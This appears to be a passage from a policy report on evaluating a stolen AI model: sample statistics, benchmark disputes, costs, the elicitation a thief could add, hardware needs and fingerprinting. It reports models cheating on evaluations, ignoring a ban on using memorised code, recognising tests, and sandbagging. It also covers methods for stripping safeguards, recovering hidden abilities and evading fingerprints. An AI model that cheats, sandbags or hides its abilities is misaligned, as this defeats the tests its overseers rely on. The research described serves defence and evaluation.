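Ten attempts leave even more uncertainty. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A thief would need hundreds of attempts on average to get through the range once at the lowest rate, but only two or three at the highest. The comparison with the best models is also weaker than it looks. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and had seven successes between them, a split at least as uneven as one against six would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

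Counting the steps completed gives more information about each attempt than recording only whether it succeeded. The gap between an average of 17 steps and one of 28.5 is better evidence of Kimi K3's relative weakness than the one success in ten attempts.

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. The 41 ExploitBench tasks all concern one piece of software, V8, so a model that is weak on V8 might fail all of them and still do well elsewhere. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task and show where the variation in the results comes from. These statistical models help testers state the uncertainty accurately, but they can't make up for missing tests.

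Even a low success rate may be a problem for a defender, because a thief can keep trying. If the true success rate on the range were 10%, a thief who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, failed attempts might alert somebody, which is one reason to test models on ranges with active defences.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If V4 Pro had been stolen instead of released, defenders would have had to choose between preparing for an attacker two months behind the frontier and one eight months behind.

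CAISI's results depended a great deal on the tests. The obvious criticism is that an American agency can make a Chinese model look weak by picking tests on which it does badly. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond (90% against 91%) and beat it on a set of competition mathematics problems (97% against 92%). It did worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 60%), and on the cyber benchmark (32% against 46%).

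CAISI replies that it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking after the fact, but not whether the set was a good one. Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI has not published it. The cyber score is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI ran only a subset of the tasks and estimated the rest with item response theory.

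Keeping tests private makes it harder for a model to pass them from memory, though. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, Help Net Security reports, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. When the researchers forbade this in a separate test, the model did it anyway. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by spotting what changed, but this won't help it find a flaw that was always there. Defenders should therefore probably trust CAISI's private benchmarks more than the public ones on which V4 Pro looked stronger.

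Other testers have ranked models differently. The Israeli firm A Security built new web applications so no model could have seen them before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, while none of the five closed models did better than 86%. The five excluded the strongest American models, and every model worked inside A Security's own system of four agents. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a model's general rank predicts how useful it is for a particular kind of attack.

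Estimates of how many months a model is behind the leading systems depend on who measures it. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems at cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and got six to seven months. A defender told that a stolen model is "six months behind" should ask which tests produced the number.

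### What the tests cost

Ten range attempts of 100 million tokens each would use a billion tokens. In May 2026, CAISI recorded DeepSeek's list prices for V4 Pro as $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $3.48 per million tokens of output and about 1.5 cents per million tokens of input that the model had already processed. A billion output tokens would cost $3,480, but an agent mostly rereads its own earlier work, so the actual cost would be much lower. If 90% of the tokens were reread input, 8% new input and 2% output, the ten attempts would cost about $220.

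The most capable models cost more to run. In AISI's test on Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, ten runs of 100 million tokens each would cost about $2,300. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the testing company Vals found lower costs on its own simulated networks, at $17 to $46 per attack with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with a DeepSeek model.

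Cost is therefore a poor reason to use small samples. The 300 runs needed to rule out a success rate above 1% would cost about $69,000 at the GPT-6.2 Astra rate, which is little for a government facing the theft of a frontier model. Defenders will probably have more trouble finding chips that can hold the model, people who can set it up and time to read what it did. The low prices also help the thief, who can afford many failed attempts.

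### Shorter tests and the errors they accept

Researchers have found many ways to get nearly the same result from fewer tasks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject. For several widely used benchmarks, less than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a larger cut by Kipnis and colleagues, who reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to fewer than 860, or less than 3%.

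Some of these methods choose a short list of questions in advance. Others are adaptive and pick each question based on the previous answers, as some computerised school exams do. Spagliardi and colleagues tried both on six safety benchmarks. On every benchmark where they could get close enough to the models' ranking on the full set of questions, the adaptive method cut the number of questions by at least 80%. On one benchmark, it cut the number by 99.9%, from 5,694 to about six.

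"Close enough" meant a rank correlation above 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. If first place is swapped with second, third with fourth and so on down a list of ten models, every model is in the wrong place but the correlation is still 0.94. Such a method can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it may not show which of two similar models is more dangerous. A ranking also doesn't show whether a model has crossed a fixed line, such as being able to complete an attack without help.

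Another approach, AISI's optstop tool, keeps all the tasks but stops repeating them once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. According to *Knowing When to Stop*, the underlying paper, the trial evaluation had 200 tasks with ten repetitions each, so between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 runs remained. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the tool requires more data, because testers may be looking for a rare success.

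These savings are likely to be smaller in an emergency. AISI tried the tool on public benchmarks such as mathematics problems and science questions, and warns that it saves less when an evaluation already has few runs. Ten attempts on a cyber range are already very few. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agent tests, which often contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, each of them expensive. Keeping only the tasks of medium difficulty can help, since nearly all models pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting whether it would have succeeded. That might be good enough for ranking models, but it seems risky for a stolen model, because the question is often whether the model can manage the last few steps.

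Many of these methods also use older models' results to identify informative questions. Ling and colleagues warn that the methods' advantage may shrink when a new model is much more capable than the older ones, and that a random sample of questions can then do about as well. An outsider with a stolen frontier model is in this situation. The owner is better placed because it has results from closely related versions.

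Adaptive testing can even take longer than running a fixed set of questions, because each question has to wait for the previous answer, whereas a fixed set can run all at once. If defenders have plenty of chips but little time, running the full set in parallel may be faster. Ling and colleagues find no reduction that is safe for every benchmark, so a sensible compromise might be to use a short test to decide where to look first, then run the full tests for the dangerous areas.

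### Where speed runs out

Some questions about what a model can do require human subjects. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. The trial had 153 participants and ran from June to August 2025, and more computing power would not have sped up the growth of their cell cultures. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many participants completed the whole set of tasks with and without AI help. They published this result about eight months after the trial began, and by then newer models had overtaken the mid-2025 models they tested.

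Written questions are a quicker substitute. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, contains 600. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, which uses the agency's new abbreviation, reports that Scale has tested roughly 30 models on it and that the best answered about 67% correctly. A defender could score a stolen model this way within a day or so of getting it to run. But the score would measure the quality of the model's answers, whereas the trial measured what people could do with them.

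Cutting the token budget saves time, but a defender who does so may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something it could do with more tokens. AISI has found that a fixed limit can make agents look less capable than they are, especially the newer ones, and some frontier tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. A quick baseline test also leaves out better tools, human guidance and further training, all of which can raise the result further.

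Tests may also have faults that evaluators discover only afterwards. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, it acknowledged that a network misconfiguration had let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model through its public interface between 4 and 25 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the group cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise it was being evaluated.

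Cheating by the model is the biggest obstacle to measuring its abilities quickly. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In June METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. To narrow that range, METR would have had to decide whether a model that gets the right answer by breaking the rules has shown the ability being tested; running the same tests again would not have helped. Cheating sometimes does show an ability that a thief could use, since a real attacker has no rules to follow, but a trick that exploits the test's scoring software is useless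 against a real company.

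## Estimating what a thief could add

A thief can make a stolen model more capable by training it further, connecting it to better software or spending more on each task, so the model that defenders face two months after the theft may be stronger than the one they tested. Defenders therefore need to estimate its worst-case capability, which is the most that a stated kind of thief could get out of it after modifying it. Testers first draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, a process called elicitation, and then judge how much further the thief could go.

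### Four ways to get more from the same weights

A thief will probably start by removing the safeguards that cause refusals. Filters that screen requests and answers sit outside the model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Refusal training takes more effort to undo, but they conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious.

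Removing refusals uncovers abilities that the model already had. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of material, can also improve the model in a chosen field. It requires suitable examples or practice tasks, people who know how to train models, and more chips than running the model does.

Tools can make a stolen model more useful without any training. A web browser lets the model look up facts it never learned, and a program that keeps notes and divides work among several copies of the model can help it complete long tasks. A thief can also use more computation per task, by letting the model work longer or by running it many times and keeping the best result. Neither method changes the weights, so a thief can use both from the first day the model runs.

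### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to measure what a thief could add, before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect training data and could spend at least $1 million on chips, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That description fits a thief fairly well, since people who can build such a model have less reason to steal one.

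They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and, with mild tuning, left its general abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it on public and internal question sets while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find hidden text.

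Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety rules, at which it assumes a model could, for example, meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

The training raised many of the biology scores. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version outscored human experts. The modified version still trailed experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

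In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated networks without hints. The training had no refusals to remove, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these cyber tasks. The browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field.

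Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. If that holds for other models, a baseline test with refusals off and good tools attached will already capture much of the worst case. It may not hold for a stolen checkpoint from early in training. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively before the study began, and a thief might improve a less-trained version far more. Wallace and colleagues also say that their training data were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might have done better.

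OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so gpt-oss probably looks more dangerous relative to them than it was. This matters to a developer deciding whether a release would add to the risk, but it matters less after a theft, when defenders mostly need to know what the stolen model could do.

Leaving knowledge out of a model's training data may not stop a thief from adding it later. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but once both models had lost their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues find the wider evidence mixed. They report that removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to give more lasting protection than removing a niche topic. In March 2026 they still listed testing models under hostile modification as an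 open technical problem.

### How little it takes to recover hidden ability

Other researchers have studied a narrower problem, which they call sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test. A developer may have trained the model to hide an ability, a flawed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may have only suppressed it, or the model may detect that it is being tested and underperform. Defenders who rely on the low score could badly underestimate what the thief can do after finding a way to restore the full ability.

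To study this, researchers hide an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had recovered.

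Fine-tuning on one good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. When a weaker model had written the answers, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, however many examples the researchers used.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not worked answers. One version used 32,000 attempts, in 50 rounds of 640. It recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model so rarely produced a good solution that there was almost nothing to reward.

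*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities in models of this kind. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover these abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks. Steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, failed.

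*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added a time limit and an opponent. Researchers from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and the other had to identify them. After 160 person-hours without training the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. With 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it still classified only two correctly.

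Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than identifying the models that hid it. One correct worked example of the tested task restored full performance in both models. However, the team confirmed this for the second model only after the game, and ran out of time to try it on tasks with tools. Training the models not to refuse didn't restore the ability, and training on a different task didn't help with the model that held back on just one kind of test. These failures matter because a hurried tester might well remove the refusals and assume that nothing else is hidden.

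Fine-tuning also improved some of the honest models, and it raised one sandbagging model's score by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. This makes it harder to tell whether a model was hiding its ability. A worst-case estimate should include the extra ability whether it was hidden or newly learned, because a thief could also get it by fine-tuning.

By August 2026 Le and colleagues had overturned part of the earlier conclusion about steering. They located the internal signal that separates a model's honest state from its sandbagging state and set it to its honest value. In one small model the signal was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. The ability returned suddenly at roughly +31, about 61% of the way between the two. Setting the signal to zero fell short of that point and recovered only 26% of the lost performance. Across 11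 password-locked models, setting it to its honest value recovered between 94% and 101%, and two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging responses were enough to find the signal.

The method also worked on models that had learned to fail whenever a prompt looked like an evaluation. One of these scored 85% normally and 4% when it detected a test, and the researchers recovered about 99% of the difference. The method failed against circuit-breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's internal signals in a new way at every step. It also needs a sample of honest behaviour, which testers of a real stolen model may not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) addresses this by writing the start of the model's answer, which restores part of the ability and gives a rough estimate of the honest state.

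Training on worked examples seems to be the most reliable remedy so far. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning in a replica of OpenAI's biosecurity set-up, but fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly restored the models' abilities.

All these researchers planted the hidden abilities themselves, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such abilities may be easier to elicit than those a model hides for its own reasons. The models were also small. The largest in Taylor's game had 70 billion parameters, one fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Testers also need a correct example of the task, which may not exist if the task is harder than anything people or other models have done. The owner of a stolen model may find examples in its own test records, so outside testers have another reason to ask the owner for help.

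### What more computation buys

Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits on seven benchmarks to between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

The gains depended heavily on the subject. Raising the usual limit to the new one added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. It added about the same on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but that test used only 12 problems. The gain was 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and about one point or less on two software benchmarks, where the usual limits were already high.

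The cyber results are the most worrying for defenders. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably because the oldest was too weak to get further and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if it gains at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low threshold, but it means that the tests had not reached the limit of what those models could do.

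Newer models generally made better use of large amounts of computation, but in OpenAI's 2025 study extra computation had added little. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching a copy of the software for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

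Repeated attempts also help more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added about 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and about 9 when they did not. Hackers often get this feedback without extra work, because they can see whether an attack opened the system. Somebody who asks a model for help with chemistry may have to carry out the experiment to learn whether the answer was right. Extra tokens should therefore help a thief more with hacking than with most laboratory work.

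Returns diminish as a single run gets longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that all of them kept improving, but that beyond some point a fresh start was a better use of tokens than continuing the same run. The best of ten independent attempts by a model will beat one more attempt by the same model 10 times out of 11. Odds of ten to one equal 400 points on the chess-style scale that CAISI uses, so each tenfold increase in spending on fresh attempts adds 400 points. To get this gain, the thief must be able to tell which attempt was best, and running the attempts side by side requires enough chips.

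Extra tokens help less on some tasks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents tasked with training other models. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last roughly 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder problems, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their original plan, although they needed a different one.

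*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending per task raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but brought no meaningful gain on a test of defensive security work. This is one comparison between two benchmarks, so it may not generalise. If it does, a thief would gain more from a large token budget than a defender who runs the same model to investigate attacks.

### Who can run the model

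A thief can do none of this without enough chips to hold the model. Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips. The chip maker AMD (2026) puts the actual files at about 1.56 terabytes, which raises the minimum to 20. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

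| Set-up for Kimi K3 | Chips |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum at 4 bits, 80 GB chips | 18 |
| Minimum for the published files, 80 GB chips | 20 |
| Working set-up on 80 GB chips (Hyperstack) | 32 |
| Working set-up on newer AMD MI355X chips (AMD) | 8 |
| Efficient service for many users (Moonshot's advice, according to Kargwal) | 64 or more |
| Estimate for a 16-bit version, 80 GB chips (from Spheron AI's memory figure) | 76 |

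The working set-up needs 32 chips because the software has to divide parts of the model evenly among them. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains that 32 is the only number that satisfies this rule on 80-gigabyte chips. Hyperstack rents out chips, so it has an interest in making the job look easy. Its price for all 32 is $64 an hour at the rate for spare capacity, or about $1,500 a day and $46,000 for 30 days. A small criminal group could afford this without buying any chips.

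The chips also have to be close together. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a widely used program for running models, spreading the model over several servers in this way requires InfiniBand, a fast type of cabling found in data centres, so a thief can't simply connect 32 home computers. One server with eight of the newest chips avoids the problem. Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but that advice is about efficiency, which matters much less to a thief with one user than to a company with millions.

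Spheron AI, another rental company, estimates that a version of Kimi K3 with 16 bits per parameter would need about 6,060 gigabytes of memory, or 76 chips of 80 gigabytes. A thief who stole that version could compress it to 4 bits and run it on roughly a quarter of the hardware, possibly with some loss of ability. Testers should also measure a compressed copy, since a thief with little money would probably run that one. Fully retraining a model takes several times as much memory as running it, so some thieves could use a model that they could not improve much. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory than full retraining, so more thieves could use them.

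A, the thief's set-up time, depends on software as well as hardware. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering requests 11 minutes after launch, using SGLang, another program for running models. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for the model on the day Moonshot published the weights, after a preview the week before. An unreleased closed model will have no such public software. A thief who also took the owner's inference code might still be ready within a day or two of finding the chips, but one without it might need months. In the invented example with a 101-day window, cutting A from 10 days to 1 lengthens the window to 110 days.

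### Writing down a worst-case estimate

An estimate of what a thief could do with a stolen model should specify the thief's skill, budget and time, because an intelligence service could do far more than a student with a laptop. It should also give a range of scores on a particular test and a date for retesting.

Testers might write, to use invented numbers, that a team of five experienced engineers with $1 million and 60 days could raise the model's success rate on a set of professional hacking challenges from 30% to between 40% and 60%. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run ten copies of a model as large as Kimi K3 for about 65 days. The low end of the range should be the testers' own best result, since the thief could presumably do as well with the same resources. The high end is a judgement. Testers can base it on a stand-in, as Wallace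 and colleagues did when they used o3 without refusals to represent what an adversary might get by other means. If results are still rising at the largest token budget, testers can also extrapolate, with less confidence the further they go.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of computation instead of at one limit. The results then show what thieves with different budgets could do, from people with little money at the low end to a rich attacker at the high end.

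Defenders can estimate what a thief could add without delaying the response. In Taylor's game, the fine-tuning phase took 80 person-hours, or about 20 hours each for a team of four. In the running example, testers could spend the first week on baseline tests and the second on elicitation while others spend the same 14 days building countermeasures. The window would then be no longer than with baseline tests alone.

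The thief's improvements also take time, so one model can have two set-up times. Suppose the thief has the stolen model running on day 10 and a fine-tuned version on day 70, and the defenders finish on day 111. The thief then has 60 days with the original and 41 with the fine-tuned version. If the defenders prepared only for the original, their defences may not stop the fine-tuned version even after day 111.

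The estimate needs a retest date because methods improve. Le and colleagues took only about a year to overturn a published conclusion that steering doesn't work. Three months might be a reasonable default, with an earlier retest if someone publishes a method that works on a similar model, chip prices fall sharply, or the defenders discover that the thief took more than they thought.

### Would ordinary criminals get that far?

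One could object that few real attackers resemble the one these estimates describe. Wallace and colleagues gave their imaginary attacker OpenAI's best training methods and at least $1 million of computing, and they note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. Most criminals have neither the resources nor the expertise. If defenders always prepare for this attacker, they may spend months on attacks that nobody attempts and neglect simpler ones that happen every day.

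The objection is persuasive for a secret theft by a group with modest skills, and for harms that depend on laboratory work, where the user of a better model still has to do the physical work. It is much weaker when the model becomes public, because only one capable person has to modify the model and share the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Better tools spread in the same way. Running the largest models costs $64 an hour, which excludes far fewer people than the skill needed to modify them does.

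Defenders could therefore make two estimates, one for experts and one for ordinary criminals. After a secret theft, the relevant estimate is for the most capable group that plausibly has the weights. After a leak, defenders should start from what ordinary criminals can do on the first day and assume that they will catch up with experts as modified versions circulate.

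## Recognising the stolen model in use

Once modified copies of a stolen model circulate, defenders have to recognise it under other names and when other people are running it. If a suspicious model is available for download, they can test whether its weights derive from the stolen ones. If someone sells access to it, defenders can only send it prompts and study the outputs. After an attack, they may have only the traces the attacker left in a network's logs.

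After a secret theft, the owner may first learn of it when someone recognises a copy of the model in use, which ends the discovery period, D. Defenders may also be able to tell from the copy which checkpoint the thief took, and therefore which test results apply.

### Comparing the weights

A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or outputs that identifies the model or its descendants. The simplest fingerprint is the weights themselves. After months of training, the weights are so settled that fine-tuning barely changes their overall pattern, while models trained from different random starting points have dissimilar patterns.

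A thief can defeat a direct comparison of weights without harming the model. Suppose a model multiplies a number by 6 and then by 4. If the thief changes these weights to 12 and 2, the result is the same but neither weight matches the original. Real models allow many changes of this kind, including reordering their internal units.

Zeng and colleagues (2024) designed HuRef to withstand such tricks. It uses the attention layers, the parts of a model that determine how much each token affects the others. Two tables of weights in each of these layers, W_Q and W_K, affect the attention scores only through their product. HuRef takes the vectors X that represent a chosen set of tokens and calculates

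M = X · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · Xᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. A thief who multiplies W_Q by some matrix has to apply the matching inverse to W_K, or the model stops working, and the two changes cancel out in M. Reordering the numbers in each token's vector cancels out too. The investigator calculates M and similar products for both models and measures how closely they match. This requires both sets of weights, but nobody has to run either model.

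REEF, from Zhang and colleagues (2025), compares what happens inside the two models when they read the same texts. For each model, the investigator records an internal vector for every text and makes a table of how similar each text's vector is to every other's. With 200 texts, each table has 200 rows and 200 columns, however large the model. After subtracting the averages from both tables, K and L, the investigator calculates

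similarity = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A score of 1 means that the two models see the same pattern of likenesses among the texts, and a score near 0 means that the patterns have little in common. Zhang and colleagues reported that REEF still recognised descendants after fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of related models), reordering and pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller.

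Comparisons of the weights are less robust. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), long further training and structured pruning, which removes whole units, can change the weights enough to weaken such methods. The paper proposes tracking how a model's internal signals develop as it processes a text, because they develop similarly in the original and its descendants. *modelDNA* (2026) takes its fingerprints from samples of the weights, which is attractive when the files run to terabytes.

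*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern that distinguishes its refusals. This fingerprint survived fine-tuning, merging and compression to fewer bits, but it was vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, which a thief would probably try first.

### Planting a trigger in advance

A developer can also train a model to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. The developer can later check a suspicious service just by asking the question through an ordinary chat window.

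The developer also has to convince other people that it didn't choose its questions afterwards to fit the suspect's answers. Chain & Hash, which Russinovich and Salem proposed in 2024, does this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation whose result is easy to check but practically impossible to control. The developer lists its questions and possible answers, and the hash determines which answer goes with each question. If each question has 256 possible answers, a model that answers at random has about one chance in 17 million of getting three right.

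But ordinary fine-tuning can erase a trigger. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several planted fingerprints by fine-tuning the marked models for two passes through public datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. This completely erased the Chain & Hash fingerprint and made another method, IF-SFT, unreliable. Merging a marked 7-billion-parameter model with one trained for mathematics also quickly erased both. A thief might fine-tune or merge a stolen model just to improve it, and erase the fingerprint by accident.

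Newer designs seem to last longer. KinGuard trains the model on a body of knowledge instead of isolated questions and answers, and its fingerprint still worked nearly 100% of the time after merging. *ForgetMark* (2026) marks a model by making it unlearn selected answers. It reports that every marked model was recognised and that the mark survived moderate fine-tuning. But the inventors tested their own methods, and a fingerprint survives accidental changes more easily than deliberate attacks. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and bypassed all of them while keeping the models useful.

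Triggers also have to be in the checkpoint that the thief takes. If a developer adds them only just before release, it has no trigger to look for in a stolen internal version.

### Questioning a service

Without a trigger, investigators can try to identify a model from how it answers questions. LLMmap, from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), sends a service a few questions chosen because different models answer them differently. Some are about who made the model, while others provoke a refusal or contain deliberate mistakes. A program converts each question and answer into numbers, and a second program, trained on many known models, looks for the closest match. Training under varied instructions and settings helps the second program identify the model when the service's set-up is unknown.

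LLMmap can recognise a model only if it has that model's answers to compare against. If the stolen model was unreleased, only its owner can supply those answers. LLMmap identifies particular versions of models, which is a different task from proving that a heavily modified model descends from one of them.

*Stemma* (2026) tries to prove from answers alone that one model derives from another. It warns that fingerprints based on particular answers may shift with the prompt, the service's settings or further training. In simpler models that sort inputs into fixed categories, the exact borders between categories are hard to reproduce by accident, and derived models often inherit them. *Stemma* therefore looks for similar borders in language models, and reports clearer and more consistent results than earlier methods.

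A statistical test can show whether a service runs exactly the model an investigator has. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a service and from a reference copy, and measured the difference between the two sets. The investigator then shuffles the answers between the sets many times, measuring the difference each time, to see whether chance could explain the original result. If only three shuffles in a thousand produce a difference as large as the original, the two models are probably not the same. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models and found 11 whose answers didn't match those from the weights Meta had published.

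This test is much better at detecting changes to a model than at identifying stolen copies. Any fine-tuning can make a stolen copy count as different, so a mismatch doesn't rule out theft. But a match would be strong evidence of theft if the owner had never published the weights.

| Method | Access to the suspect | Work for one test | Reported accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | Arithmetic on the weights | High scores for descendants, low for unrelated models | Long retraining, structured pruning |
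| REEF | Internal signals | Up to a few hundred texts | High scores for descendants, low for unrelated models | Useless if a service shows only text |
| Chain & Hash | Answers | A handful of questions | Chance matches almost impossible | Fine-tuning and merging |
| LLMmap | Answers | 8 questions | Over 95% across 42 model versions | Needs the right model for comparison |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | About 10 answers per prompt | Typically caught 77% of altered models | Cannot recognise a modified descendant |

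None of these tests should take more than a day or so once the investigator has the suspect model and the original ready. Finding the suspect model is likely to take much longer, and if a thief keeps it on private machines, the investigator may have nothing to download or query.

### Miqu and Pangu

Two public disputes show how much the speed of tracing a model's origin depends on whether people are willing to disclose it. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed it behaved much like Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as a hosted service. About three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. He said the copy was watermarked and that Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's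 Llama 2.

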